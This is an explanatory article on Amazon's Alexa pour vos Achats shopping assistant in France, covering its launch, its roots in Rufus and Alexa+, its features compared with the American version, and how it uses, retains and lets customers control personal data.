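# Amazon's Alexa shopping assistant in France

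## The launch in France and the products behind it

Alexa pour vos Achats ("Alexa for your shopping") is an AI shopping assistant that Amazon opened to its customers in France in November 2026. It is part of the Amazon shopping app and Amazon.fr. Customers write requests in ordinary language, such as for birthday present ideas or a comparison of two products, and the assistant answers with text and links to goods on Amazon.

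Amazon made the assistant by merging two existing products, Rufus and Alexa+. Rufus, a chatbot for questions about goods in Amazon's store, launched in France in late 2024. Alexa+, the rebuilt version of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, followed in May 2026. When the merged assistant launched in France, it had been running in the United States for six months under the name Alexa for Shopping.

The assistant is free. Schmid (2026) reported in *Amazon lance une nouvelle assistante shopping personnelle basée sur Alexa en France*, an article for the technology site PhonAndroid, that customers don't need Prime, Amazon's paid membership, or an Echo, its smart speaker, but do need to be signed in to an Amazon account. They open the assistant by using an icon at the top left of the page on the website, or a blue letter "a" at the bottom of the screen in the app. The "a" appears after they install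 the latest update.

### The date of the launch

French technology sites reported the launch on Monday 16 November 2026. *Amazon a lancé Alexa pour vos Achats en France* (Boero, 2026) appeared on Clubic that afternoon, and Schmid's article followed that evening. Schmid wrote only that the service was now available, which does not establish which day it launched.

*Alexa pour vos Achats promet le meilleur prix* (2026), a review by Le Recul, a French site that checks the promises of AI products, dates both the launch and Amazon's French press release to 13 November. That was a Friday, so a weekend would account for most of the delay in coverage. The review quotes the release's promise to help customers compare and find the right products at the best price. Schmid quotes the same words as Amazon's own explanation, so both very probably worked from the same text.

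Amazon also opened the assistant in Germany and Austria that week, on 12 November and on the same terms, according to Hesse (2026) in *Alexa für Shopping*. Schock (2026), in *Alexa für Shopping startet in Deutschland*, gives the same date and cites Amazon's German press page. Schock's site discloses that it produces its news with AI tools, so it helps that Hesse's date matches. Amazon launched the assistant in Canada the same week, also free and without requiring Prime or an Echo, as Blake (2026) reported on 12 November in *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada*.

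The launch is best dated to 13 November, and French press coverage followed on 16 November. The exact launch day rests on Le Recul and could be off by a day, but either way Amazon had the assistant in place about two weeks before Black Friday.

### Language models, retrieval and shopping agents

A large language model writes the answers. This is an AI system that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a passage plausibly, and with further training it can answer requests in ordinary language. It writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Its training also ended at some point in the past, so it needs another source for current prices, such as what a kettle costs today.

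The usual remedy is retrieval, in which other software looks up relevant material, such as the product page, some reviews or the customer's past orders, and passes it to the model with the question. For example, one of Amazon's sample questions is whether a particular jacket is machine washable. A model working from memory could only go by what is true of most jackets, but with the listing and the reviews it can answer about this one, provided the listing is right. Amazon said in 2025 that Rufus used several language models together with retrieval.

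A shopping agent answers questions and also carries out steps of the purchase for the customer, such as searching, filling a cart, or placing an order when a price falls far enough. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* describes the whole industry as moving from search boxes towards such agents. Alexa for Shopping is a chatbot with some of an agent's abilities, which the industry calls "agentic", as in the headline of MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026).

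Other companies also make shopping agents, and Amazon has been unenthusiastic about letting these outside agents visit its site. Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent* reports that Amazon blocks many bots, although its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company to work with some outside agents eventually.

### Rufus

Amazon released a beta of Rufus in February 2024 to a small group of American customers using its mobile app. Amazon said at the time that it had trained the chatbot on its product catalogue, customer reviews, the questions and answers customers post on product pages, and information from across the web. Shoppers could ask what to consider when buying headphones, what they needed for golf in cold weather, or whether the item on the screen was suitable for a beginner. All American customers had access by 12 July 2024,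 according to PPC Land's *Amazon merges Rufus and Alexa into one shopping assistant* (2026).

Amazon brought Rufus to Europe that autumn. Engadget's *Amazon’s AI-powered shopping assistant Rufus launches in Europe today* dates the British launch to September 2024 and describes the beta that followed in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, which would take some weeks to reach everyone. In its announcement of the beta, Amazon offered it to selected customers when they next updated the app, and warned that generative AI (AI that produces text or images) would not always get things exactly right.

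When Alexa pour vos Achats launched in 2026, French customers had already been able to ask an Amazon chatbot shopping questions for about two years. Much of the new assistant continued that service under another name.

Rufus had changed in the meantime. In 2025, Amazon described the chatbot in its American store as remembering details about a customer's household and, for Prime members, automatically buying an item once it reached a chosen price. It is less clear how many of these additions French users had before November 2026, so the American feature list should not be assumed to apply to the French beta.

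### Alexa and Alexa+

Alexa, the other product behind the assistant, has a much longer history in France. Amazon (2018) announced the arrival of the original Alexa and the Echo there on 5 June 2018. Alexa+ is the same assistant rebuilt around generative AI so that it can hold a conversation and handle requests that take several steps. Amazon first presented it in February 2025 (T3, *Alexa Plus is now your personal shopper on Amazon too*) and then launched it abroad country by country.

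Alexa+ came to France fairly late in its European launch. Amazon (2026) lists the United Kingdom on 19 March 2026, Italy on 15 April, Spain on 23 April, Germany and Austria on 7 May, and France on 26 May. In each country, it began with a free introductory period that Amazon calls Early Access. Customers join by buying a suitable new Echo or, if they already own a compatible device, by registering for an invitation. When Early Access ends in France, Alexa+ will cost €22.99 a month for anyone without Prime. Early Access was still running there in October, when Besquent (2026), in *Alexa+ parle français depuis mai*, recommended a discounted Echo Dot as a way to join.

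The two products are easy to confuse because both carry the Alexa name and came to France in the same year. Alexa+ is the general assistant, for things such as music, the smart home and calendars. Access to it is conditional for now, and customers will later have to pay for it. Alexa pour vos Achats, the shopping assistant, is free and has no entry condition, so a French customer who has never used Alexa+ can open it today. The merger presumably adds little for that customer at first, because the shopping assistant has no earlier Alexa+ conversations to draw on. This must be true of many people in France, where Alexa+ was less than six months old and still in Early Access.

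### The American merger and the reasons for it

Amazon announced the merged assistant in the United States on 13 May 2026 and planned to bring it to every American customer over the following week. The name Rufus disappeared from the store, but shoppers would notice the assistant's move to the main search bar more. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) explains that people previously had to click an icon to start Rufus, whereas AI-written answers would now appear by default when someone typed a suitable question into the bar.

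Amazon's stated reason for combining Rufus and Alexa+ was continuity. Rufus had product knowledge and customers' Amazon purchase records, while Alexa+ had their conversations at home and the preferences they had mentioned in them. Amazon's launch announcement gives the example of a parent who discusses ideas for a school science fair with an Echo and settles on a homemade volcano. The next day, the parent asks the shopping app for supplies for the project "that we talked about" and gets materials for a volcano. Rajiv Mehta, the vice president in charge of conversational shopping, summed up the appeal as "you don’t have to start over". Browsing and buying on Amazon also inform what Alexa says through the speaker at home. Amazon's American help page, *About Alexa for Shopping*, calls the result one assistant with shared memory.

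Outside observers found more mundane reasons, and I think the two accounts are compatible.

ignore

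## What the assistant does and how it produces an answer

Amazon has described the American assistant in far more detail than the French one. For the United States, it published a launch announcement in May 2026 and a guide with sample wording for nearly every function, which it updated on 29 October. For France, the list of functions comes from the November press release, as Schmid and Le Recul reported it. Schmid wrote a news report, and Le Recul checked Amazon's documents and prices without using the assistant on an account. A "yes" for France in the table below therefore means only that Amazon has announced the function there.

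Company documents like these are good evidence of what Amazon built the assistant to do, and often of which words or buttons start a function. They don't show how well it works, such as how often a comparison gets a battery life wrong. Amazon warns on its American help page that the assistant "may not always get things right".

| Function | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to shopping questions | Yes | Yes |
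| AI summaries in search and on product pages | Yes | Yes |
| Side-by-side comparison | Yes | Yes |
| Personal buying guide | Yes | Yes |
| One-year price history | Yes | Yes |
| Price alerts | Yes, but perhaps not at a price the customer chooses | Yes, at a chosen price |
| Cart filled from past orders | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduled purchases | Yes, but it is unclear who places the order | Yes, the customer checks out |
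| Automatic buying at a set price | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| Shop Direct and Buy for Me | Unconfirmed | Yes, for some products |
| Managing lists, subscriptions and the account | Unconfirmed | Yes, since October 2026 |
| Shopping by text message | No | By invitation |

### Questions, summaries and comparisons

The simplest way to use the assistant is to chat with it. The customer opens it with its icon and types a question, such as whether "this blender" crushes ice, and the assistant interprets "this" as the product on the screen. It also answers questions about existing orders, such as where a parcel is or when the customer last bought batteries.

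The search bar in the American app also accepts such questions, and software decides whether the text is a question for the assistant or an ordinary search. Canadian customers had the same option at launch, according to Blake. The French search bar probably works this way too, but Schmid describes only the icon.

The AI summaries appear without the customer asking for them. When a customer searches for a type of product, a short text above the results introduces the category and the main things to look for. Product pages have their own summaries. Schmid confirms that the summaries appear in both places in France.

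Customers can compare two products by naming them in the chat. In the American service, they can also select several items in the search results or press "Compare with Similar" on a product page. The assistant then shows the products side by side. ConsumerAffairs' *‘Alexa+ for Shopping’ can now track prices, compare products* lists price, features, reviews, weight, battery life, waterproofing and materials among the things it compares. Schmid mentions a detailed comparison of two products in France but doesn't say whether the other two methods are available there.

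The assistant writes buying guides for customers who don't yet know which products to compare. A customer describes a need or asks a question, such as what to consider when shopping for a surfboard, and the guide covers features, prices and reviews. In the United States and Canada, the assistant draws on the wider web as well as Amazon's store. French customers get a guide by describing what they need, but Schmid doesn't say which sources the assistant uses to write it.

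American customers can also add a photo to the chat. Amazon's examples include asking how to clean a stained rug and having the assistant add the items on a handwritten shopping list to the cart. If someone asks it to set a timer or turn on the living room lights, the assistant sends them to the Alexa+ app or website.

### Price history and price alerts

An American customer can see what Amazon has charged for a product by tapping "Price History" on the product page or by asking the assistant, for example, whether the item has been on sale in the past 30 days. The assistant gives the current price and shows how it has changed over 30, 90 or 365 days. Amazon says the feature covers hundreds of millions of products. It tracks Amazon's own prices, so it doesn't show whether another shop is cheaper.

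The price history in the French version also goes back a year. Langumier (2026), in *Amazon affiche enfin l’historique des prix*, an article for the news site Numerama, reported that French customers could already see price history through Rufus in August, before the launch, but only for certain products. In Germany, the feature started on the desktop site, according to Stegmüller in *Amazon*, an article for the hardware site Hardwareluxx.

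How far back the record goes varies by country. For Japan, AiSeek's *Amazon、日本で買い物AIの名称を刷新* (2026) gives 90 days and adds that some functions are missing for some products or questions. AiSeek used AI to write the article from reports by CNET Japan and Impress Watch, so the figure is second-hand, but it is plausible because the American limit was also 90 days in 2025. Blake lists the Canadian periods as 30, 60 and 365 days, while the American guide has 90 days instead of 60. The difference may be real or a mistake, but it hardly matters to a shopper who can view the full year.

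In the United States, customers can set a price alert instead of repeatedly checking a price themselves. For example, a customer can ask to be alerted when a face cream costs $75. The system checks the price regularly and sends a notification when it reaches that amount. The notification can also come through an Echo. In one of Amazon's examples, the speaker announces that a laptop has reached its target price, and the customer tells Alexa to buy it. That spoken request is the only confirmation. Households can require a voice code or turn voice purchasing off, as explained in *Shopping with Alexa*, Amazon's help page for American customers.

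It is unclear whether customers in France could set a price for alerts at launch. Schmid writes that customers can receive an alert when an item falls below a certain price, and Le Recul lists alerts for price drops. But Amazon launched the assistant in Germany and Canada that same week without letting customers choose a price for alerts. Schock reports that this feature would come to Germany in the following weeks and months, and Blake reports the same for Canada. Germany did have more general notifications about deals from the start.

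France may have received the full function earlier than its neighbours. It is at least as likely that French customers also began with general notifications, and that the press release or the reports on it did not distinguish between the two.

### Filling the cart and scheduling purchases

Le Recul confirms that the French assistant can fill a cart from past orders. The customer writes something like "add my regular dog treats", and the system searches the order history, picks the matching product and puts it in the cart. American customers can make vaguer requests, such as reordering everything they used for a pumpkin pie, and the assistant suggests substitutes for anything out of stock. Amazon does not explain how the system chooses when a customer has bought three brands of dog treats in a year, but the customer can catch a wrong choice in the cart before paying.

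Scheduled purchases let the assistant repeat a shopping task without a new request each time. In the United States, they are part of a feature called Scheduled Actions. The customer taps the "+" beside the message bar, or asks the assistant, to set up a task such as adding healthy snacks for the children to the cart every month. At the scheduled time, the system looks for suitable products and either notifies the customer or adds them to the cart. The customer still has to review the cart and check out.

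Le Recul says that in the French version, orders go through automatically. If so, a French customer who schedules a monthly coffee order will receive the coffee, while an American customer will find it waiting in the cart. Le Recul did not set up such an order, so its description may be a loose reading of the press release. Schock lists two automations at the German launch, a monthly reorder and a purchase as soon as a product falls below €15, which gives the description some support.

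The German purchase below €15 closely resembles a separate American function that buys products automatically at a set price. An American customer can tell the assistant to buy a T-shirt when it costs $15 or less, or headphones when they are 30% off. The system checks the price and places the order using the customer's default payment method and address.

According to Amazon's 2025 description of Rufus, only Prime members could use automatic buying. A request stayed active for six months unless the customer cancelled it. After an order, the customer received a notification and had 24 hours to cancel for free. In its October 2026 guide, Amazon describes the function without mentioning Prime, so it may have dropped that condition.

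Neither Schmid nor Le Recul reports that the assistant in France can buy a product automatically at a price the user chooses. Schock's German example makes it more likely that France has this feature or soon will, but the example comes from an AI-assisted account of a page about Germany.

### Products from other shops, text messages and newer functions

In the United States, the assistant can also show products that Amazon doesn't sell. This feature, called Shop Direct, lists products from other online stores, and tapping one takes the customer to that store's website to buy it. Some products have a "Buy for Me" button. If the customer presses it, Amazon's software goes through the other store's checkout and fills in the customer's payment and delivery details.

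*Amazon lässt mit „Buy for Me“-Service aufhorchen* (2025), a post on the trade blog Exciting Commerce, quotes Amazon's announcement of a Buy for Me beta in April 2025 for some American customers, with a limited number of brand stores. Amazon has since built Buy for Me into the American assistant, but Le Recul reports that in France every recommendation leads to a product page on Amazon. When French customers ask for the best product of a given type, the assistant therefore chooses among Amazon's offers.

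Shopping by text message is even newer and is also a US feature. Amazon began inviting customers in early November 2026 and let others join a waiting list, according to Begeek's *Amazon veut faire d’Alexa un assistant shopping par SMS avant Noël* (2026). Invited customers accept the terms and link a phone number, and the assistant then appears as a contact named "Alexa Shopping", according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026). They can then search, fill the cart and buy by message, or send a photo of an outfit to find similar items.

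At the end of October, Amazon also gave the American assistant more than 100 new actions, most of which save customers from going through menus. Customers can ask it to create a shopping list, look into an unfamiliar charge or check on a refund. They can also ask it to change a subscription from monthly delivery to every three months (Begeek, *Alexa évolue*, 2026). *Alexa for Shopping* (Schock, 2026) reported that these actions were available only in the United States and that Amazon had given no release date for Germany.

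The European versions are changing too. By 2 December, less than three weeks after the German launch, German customers could ask the assistant whether a suspicious message or call really came from Amazon (Hesse, 2026, *Amazon Alexa für Shopping prüft jetzt verdächtige Nachrichten*). The French assistant may already have more features than the press release lists.

### The models and sources behind an answer

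Amazon's most detailed account of how the assistant works is its 2025 description of Rufus. The company has since added a line at the top about the name change and left the rest of the text in place.

According to that description, the assistant runs on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform that gives software access to language models from several developers. It uses Claude Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, along with Amazon's own Nova models and a custom model that Amazon built for its store. While the customer waits, a program called a router chooses among them based on the type of question and each model's capabilities, speed and answer quality.

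The assistant probably uses a mixture of models because shoppers' questions vary. Amazon's examples range from the weather in Rome in April to the battery life of the product on the screen. A general model can handle the weather question, while a smaller, faster model could answer the battery question from one line in the product listing. Amazon has not published the rules its router uses to choose a model, so nobody outside the company can tell which model answers which question.

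The custom model draws on the same kinds of store and web material as the first Rufus. Amazon also mentions a knowledge graph, a database that links products to their attributes and customers to their preferences. For questions about products and trends, the system retrieves material from publications including *The New York Times*, *USA Today*, *Good Housekeeping* and *Vogue*.

Amazon mentions retrieval only in connection with those publications. The custom model may have learned from the catalogue and reviews in training, the system may look them up for each question, or both may be true. The system almost certainly looks up some information, since training can't supply today's price or a parcel's location.

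How much of this applies to France must be inferred. Alexa pour vos Achats very probably kept the general design of Rufus, with several models, a router and retrieval. It is less certain to use the same models, because the description is about a year old and companies often replace models. A French assistant also seems unlikely to rely on *Good Housekeeping*, but Amazon has not said which French publications, if any, replace it.

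### From an error code to an answer

An example in Amazon's launch announcement shows what the merger with Alexa+ adds. A customer asks Alexa+ on an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, about the best detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher. Later the dishwasher stops working, and the customer types "An E07 error code is flashing on my dishwasher" into the shopping app's search bar.

The software first has to recognise this as a request for help, although it contains no question. An ordinary product search would probably return dishwashers and spare parts. The assistant then needs the make, because manufacturers assign their own error codes. The customer hasn't given it this time, but it appears in the earlier conversation about detergent. The system can then find out what the code means, and a language model writes a reply explaining that the machine has a drying problem and suggesting things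 to try before calling a technician. In Amazon's account, a reset fixes the dishwasher and the customer buys nothing.

Amazon documents the beginning and end of this sequence, and the link to the earlier conversation. The rest is a reconstruction. In particular, Amazon doesn't say where the meaning of E07 comes from. It could come from the manufacturer's manual, a web page, another customer's comment under a spare part or the model's training, and these sources are not equally trustworthy.

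The example is also simpler than many real cases would be. A question about detergent may reveal the make of a dishwasher but not the exact model, and the same code can mean different things on different models from one manufacturer. The customer may also have replaced the machine since, or may have been asking about a parent's dishwasher. The system would then look up the wrong appliance and write an answer that sounded just as confident. Naming the assumed machine in the reply would help the customer spot the mistake, but Amazon doesn't say in its description whether the assistant does this.

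In France, the example works only if the customer has already discussed the dishwasher with Alexa+, which Amazon offers there but many people have never used. Anyone else can type "Bosch" with the error code and should get nearly as useful an answer.

### An order with two conditions

In Amazon's example of a more complicated Scheduled Action, a customer asks the assistant to add a particular sunscreen to the cart if the price drops to $10 and the customer hasn't bought it in the last two months.

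The system has to turn that sentence into a rule with a product, a price limit, a period without purchases and an action, presumably using the language model. Ordinary software can then look up the current price and the date of the last order and compare both with the rule. Amazon has not published this part of the design, but it probably doesn't run a language model for every check, because that would cost more and add a chance of error.

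Both conditions must hold at the same time. Suppose the customer last bought the sunscreen on 1 June. On 10 July the price falls to $9.50, but the last purchase was less than two months ago, so nothing happens. By 5 August two months have passed, but the price is back at $12. On 20 August the price drops to $9.80, and the system adds the sunscreen to the cart.

The system could still get several details wrong. It must determine whether a larger bottle of the same sunscreen counts as the same product, and whether a returned order counts as a purchase. It has no record of a bottle bought at the local pharmacy. Adding something to the cart is not a purchase, so if the customer ignores the cart, both conditions may still hold at the next check. The system will then add a second bottle unless it also checks what is already in the cart.

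Amazon says that the customer reviews the cart and checks out at the end, so the assistant spends no money before checkout. The low price may be gone by then, however. In 2025 Amazon recommended automatic buying to Prime members who wanted to be sure to "lock in" a price, which implies that an alert alone doesn't hold it.

If an American customer asks the assistant to buy a sunscreen at $10, Amazon charges the customer's default payment method as soon as the price reaches $10. Under the terms Amazon published in 2025, the customer then has 24 hours to cancel.

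## What the assistant knows about a customer

The assistant's answers can draw on a customer's past orders and searches, what people say to an Alexa speaker at home, and guesses that Amazon's software makes from all of this. That is much more than the purchase record it needs to add a customer's regular dog treats to the cart.

All of this is personal data, which EU law defines as any information about an identified or identifiable person. Amazon has explained in announcements and help pages how the American assistant uses it. For France, the most informative documents are two reports that Amazon made under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms. One is Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report* (2026). The other (Amazon, 2026) describes how Amazon profiles shoppers, which means using personal data automatically to assess or predict their traits, interests or behaviour.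 Both date from March 2026, eight months before the French launch, so they describe the rules already in place when the assistant arrived.

### Stated, recorded and inferred data

Customers provide some of the data, Amazon's systems record more as people shop, and software infers the rest. The table combines information from the European reports and Amazon's American documents.

| Data | Example | How Amazon gets it | Described for the EU |
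|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | Name, address, payment method | The customer states it | Yes |
| Purchases and returns | Non-dairy milk every week | The system records it | Yes |
| Searches and pages viewed | Four laptops in one evening | The system records it | Yes |
| Lists | Seeds on a gardening list | The customer states it | Yes |
| Product reviews | A complaint about the fit of some jeans | The customer states it, to other shoppers | Not specifically |
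| Films and books | Prime Video and Kindle history | The system records it | Yes |
| Device details | IP address and settings | The system records it | Yes |
| Conversations with Alexa | A question to an Echo about detergent | The customer states it, and the system may infer more | Yes, with consent for use in the shop |
| Family, pets, interests and diet | A cat called Benson | The customer states it or the system infers it | No, only for the United States |
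| Products likely to appeal | A book similar to earlier purchases | The system infers it | Yes |

Details about family and diet are the hardest to classify as stated or inferred. A customer may tell the assistant what a member of the household likes to eat, but recommendations can also come from purchases. Amazon explains that someone who keeps buying non-dairy milk may get recommendations for other non-dairy products, and this can happen even if the customer has never mentioned a diet.

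American customers can see such details on a page called About You, which Amazon launched in May 2026. The press noticed it in October. *A les fesses plates* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Amazon had concluded that one customer had flat buttocks and another had married a man with thin legs. *What does Amazon actually think of you?* (Hurley, 2026) called the profiles highly specific and occasionally blunt.

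Loupia attributes the profiles to purchases, searches and exchanges with Alexa. Reviews are another possible source, since Amazon lists them among the data it uses for personalisation. A customer who writes in a review that a pair of jeans sags on her flat bottom has disclosed this herself, but to warn other shoppers. Software would have to infer more to reach the same conclusion from a series of returned jeans.

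In its European report on profiling, Amazon says that the only thing it infers to personalise the store is which new types of products or services might interest a customer. Taken literally, that would rule out an entry about a customer's legs. But the report is older than both About You and the French assistant, which Amazon promotes as learning to know the customer, so the description may already be out of date.

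### From the speaker to the shop and back

In one of Amazon's American examples, a customer asks an Echo to remember that a nephew turns five on 29 July. A couple of weeks before the birthday, the customer opens the shopping app and asks for help with a present. The assistant suggests building sets and action figures that suit the boy's age and will arrive in time.

The order history alone would show a building set bought in mid-July. Amazon could guess that the customer knows a child, though many adults buy building sets for themselves. The request to the Echo includes the relationship, the nephew's age and the day of his birthday. Since the example dates from 2026, Amazon can work out his full date of birth, 29 July 2021. The nephew has no account and has not agreed to anything, and next summer the system could suggest presents for a six-year-old without asking anyone.

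A purchase list also leaves out everything that ends without a purchase, such as the dishwasher that only needed a reset.

Data also flow from the shop to Alexa on other devices. Amazon says on its American help page that Alexa remembers conversations across the shop, Echo speakers, the Alexa app and website, Fire tablets and Fire TV. Someone who compares tents in the shopping app could therefore ask an Echo what to pack for the weekend and get an answer that assumes a camping trip.

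In the EU, this exchange depends on the customer's consent. When people sign in to one of its EU stores, Amazon asks whether it may combine their store data with data from its other services. They can accept, decline or customise. Those who customise choose separately for each service, including Alexa, and Amazon shares no data from a service until they turn sharing on for it.

To apply customers' consent choices, Amazon labels data by the service that produced it. A shoe purchase, for example, is labelled as store data. When a feature in one service requests data from another, software checks the customer's consent and returns only the data it covers. If a French customer has declined to share data between services, the shopping assistant shouldn't have access to a conversation with an Echo about a school volcano project.

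It is less clear whether Amazon counts conversations with Alexa pour vos Achats as store data or Alexa data, because they take place in the store but under Alexa's name. If they are store data, the assistant can combine them with past orders whatever the customer chose. Store data seems more likely, because Amazon offers the assistant to every signed-in customer, and it would be of little use to anyone who declined if the conversations counted as Alexa data.

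### Shared accounts and speakers

Amazon says Alexa keeps track of context for the profile a customer has logged in to. This should work well on a phone that one person uses, but it is harder on a kitchen speaker because anyone in the room can talk to it.

Customers can create a voice ID, a model of their voice that lets Alexa recognise who is speaking. According to Amazon's British help page, *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy*, the company creates a voice ID only with consent and deletes it if Alexa hasn't recognised the voice for three years. On its American help page for the shopping assistant, Amazon doesn't explain what happens to a remark when the device can't identify who made it.

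Suppose a couple share an account and an Echo, and neither has a voice ID. If one of them asks the Echo which shampoos help with hair loss, the other may see hair-loss products suggested in the shopping app the next day. An order would have appeared in their shared history anyway, but these suggestions may appear even if nobody has ordered anything.

An Echo speaker can also pick up remarks that people didn't intend for it. It normally sends audio to Amazon only after it detects its wake word, such as "Alexa", but it sometimes mistakes another word, such as the name Alex, for the wake word. In the United States, joining Alexa+ turns on a mode that lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word.

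Anyone who uses Alexa accepts the terms on behalf of everyone else who uses it under the same account, according to the American version of Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026). The British version, Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2025), contains the same clause in a contract with Amazon Media EU, so the French terms very probably have it too. Amazon also records the answer to its consent prompt when someone signs in to the account, so whoever clicks "Accept" presumably decides for the whole household.

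### Reviewing, correcting and deleting

The simplest way for customers to check what the assistant knows about them is to ask it, "What do you know about me?" American customers can then update the details in the chat or on the About You page. *How to find your Amazon 'About You' page* (Shanklin, 2026) explains how to find and edit that page, which suggests that many people hadn't come across it. On a phone, customers open the "Me" tab, tap their name and choose "About You".

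On this page, customers can add information, correct it, or remove what they don't want Amazon to use for personalisation. Removing a detail such as "vegan" presumably doesn't delete the orders that suggested it, and Amazon doesn't say in its guide to the page whether the system could infer it again later.

Customers can read and delete their conversations, including what they have typed to the shopping assistant, on a page called Review Alexa History. But deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete what the system learned from it. Amazon says in its American privacy FAQ, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, that it may keep records of products the customer searched for, files they shared, and preferences and other information they gave Alexa.

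A customer who deletes the conversation about the nephew may therefore still get gift ideas in July. To remove the information about him, the customer would also have to check the profile for his birthday. Even then, the building set would still be in the order history.

Amazon mentions several other limits in the same FAQ:

- Deletion takes time, and the data may go on shaping Alexa's answers until it is complete.
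- If a customer clicks "thumbs down" on a chat in the Alexa app, Amazon keeps a copy of the text along with the feedback.
- Customers who have switched their account from one country's store to another must delete their history separately for each. The British help page contains the same rule for voice recordings, so it probably also applies to someone who has moved from Amazon.de to Amazon.fr.

Users of the older Alexa can delete recordings by voice, for example by saying "delete everything I said today". Amazon warns on its British help page that anyone with access to the speaker can do this if the account holder turns on voice deletion in the privacy settings. Alexa+ users have to delete recordings in the settings instead, according to Amazon's American help page *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*.

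It isn't entirely clear which of these pages French customers have. Loupia describes About You as an American page, and the French launch coverage doesn't mention it. The Alexa history page is older than the merger and has a British equivalent, so France very probably has one too.

### Retention, training and advertising in France

Le Recul reports that, under the 17 October 2026 version of the Alexa terms on Amazon.fr, Amazon keeps customers' exchanges with Alexa, their lists and their purchase history to personalise answers. The American terms contain a very similar clause, which also covers music playlists and information from outside services that customers link to Alexa, such as an email account.

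Amazon has no single time limit for keeping what it knows about a customer. In its European report on profiling, Amazon says it keeps its predictions about what a customer might like for at most 13 months. It keeps the underlying personal data for as long as the purposes in its privacy notice require. These include personalisation, so an order from many years ago could still influence a suggestion today.

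Amazon's British help page for Alexa is probably the closest guide to the French rules. Customers can have Amazon delete voice recordings automatically after 3 or 18 months. They can also choose to save no recordings, in which case Amazon keeps the written transcripts for 30 days. The American FAQ applies the same periods to typed requests, but the British page doesn't mention typing. This omission matters because most people will use the shopping assistant on a phone or computer.

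Amazon also uses customers' requests to train its models. On its British page, it says that it uses requests to Alexa to train its speech recognition and language understanding systems, and that people review an extremely small sample. On its American page, it adds that it may use shopping conversations to improve product search, and that it may keep a system trained on someone's data after deleting the data. Both pages offer a setting to limit this use, but only for voice recordings. French customers should probably assume that Amazon can train its models on what they type.

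Advertising has its own consent prompt in the EU. If customers accept, Amazon can use data from one service to choose the ads they see on another. Here too, they can decide about Alexa separately. If they refuse, Amazon asks again after 365 days. Customers can change either choice at any time in the "Data & Privacy" section of their account settings.

Amazon says in the *Privacy Notice* for its European companies, as published on its British site, that it is not in the business of selling customers' personal information. It could still use the information for advertising, because it sells ad space itself and can match ads to shoppers without giving advertisers anyone's shopping history.

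### Whether customers can switch it off

Le Recul reports that Amazon's American customer service has acknowledged that customers can't switch the assistant off. It reports no similar acknowledgement for France, but an off switch there seems unlikely because the assistant is part of the store. Customers can ignore the icon, but they will still see the AI summaries.

French customers can limit the data the assistant uses. They can refuse to share data between the store and Alexa, which should stop the store from using their conversations with an Echo and stop the Echo from using data about their shopping in its answers. Deleting the Alexa history removes the text of past conversations.

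On the Recommendation Preferences page, customers can opt out of all the inferences Amazon makes to personalise the store. However, Amazon's examples are ordinary recommendations, such as a row of products on the homepage, so opting out may not affect what the assistant writes in a chat.

None of these settings removes the order history, which the assistant needs in order to find a customer's regular dog treats. French customers can therefore limit the assistant's memory, but they probably can't turn it off.

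### The advice about sensitive data

On its American help page, Amazon advises customers not to share information with Alexa, "like sensitive personal data", if they don't want Amazon to use it. This works for information that Alexa would learn only if the customer stated it. For example, someone with diabetes can ask for comfortable walking shoes without mentioning the diabetes.

The advice is much less useful for data that the system records or infers. A review of an Echo speaker by the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, *Amazon Echo Dot*, gives an example. If a customer orders a pregnancy test through Alexa, Amazon knows that she might be pregnant even though she hasn't told Alexa so, and ads for baby clothes and cribs may follow. To keep this from Amazon, she would have to buy the test somewhere else.

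Inferences can also be wrong. Regular orders of non-dairy milk may point to an allergy or a vegan diet, or the customer may just like oat milk in coffee. People can hardly withhold a fact that isn't true, and they may not discover the mistake unless they look at their profile. The man with the thin legs couldn't have followed the advice if the information came from his wife's account.

For sensitive subjects, inferring which products interest a customer differs little from inferring facts about the customer. Amazon could say that it does only the first in Europe, but a prediction that a customer will want prenatal vitamins reveals almost as much as a note that she is pregnant.

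Customers can control inferred data only after the inference has been made, through steps such as removing an entry from About You or opting out in Recommendation Preferences. The American advice doesn't mention either of these controls.

### Better help, or payment in data

Amazon says it uses all this information because its store has millions of products and people need help finding the right ones. It says purchases are among the most useful data because they come directly from a customer's choices. In a general statement on privacy, Amazon says it uses data responsibly to improve its services and prioritizes transparency, customer control and security.

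The argument is strongest for functions that can't work without a record, such as reordering a product or finding a parcel. It also makes sense for the dishwasher, because an assistant that knows the make doesn't have to ask for it. It is weaker for predictions about what someone might buy next. Amazon says it couldn't personalise the store as effectively without profiling, but it says in the same report that it collects no metrics on the impact of its profiling techniques. It also already uses methods that don't involve profiling, such as showing products that people often buy together.

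Le Recul's criticism is that customers get the assistant without paying money but give up their data in exchange. Begeek's *Amazon veut qu’Alexa anticipe vos achats* (2026) raises a related concern about "Update Me When", a function that notifies customers when, for example, a favourite author publishes a book or a brand launches a new range. Customers have to set up these alerts themselves for now, but Begeek expects Amazon to start suggesting them, and describes the result as a machine that tries to guess what people will want to buy next.

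The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, objects to the way Amazon asks for consent. PPC Land's *Irish privacy group urges DMA action against Amazon consent violations* reports that the group warned in 2022 that large platforms would rely on "one single all-encompassing consent" to combine all their data about a person. Customers who click "Accept" on Amazon's prompt agree to the sharing for all the listed services at once, and only those who click "Customise" are offered separate choices.

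Amazon gains data from the assistant, but customers in France can refuse to share data between Alexa and the shop, refuse the use of their Alexa data for ads elsewhere, and still shop on Amazon.fr. The launch terms don't make either consent a condition of using the assistant. Most of the order history would exist without the assistant, because Amazon needs records of what it has sold.

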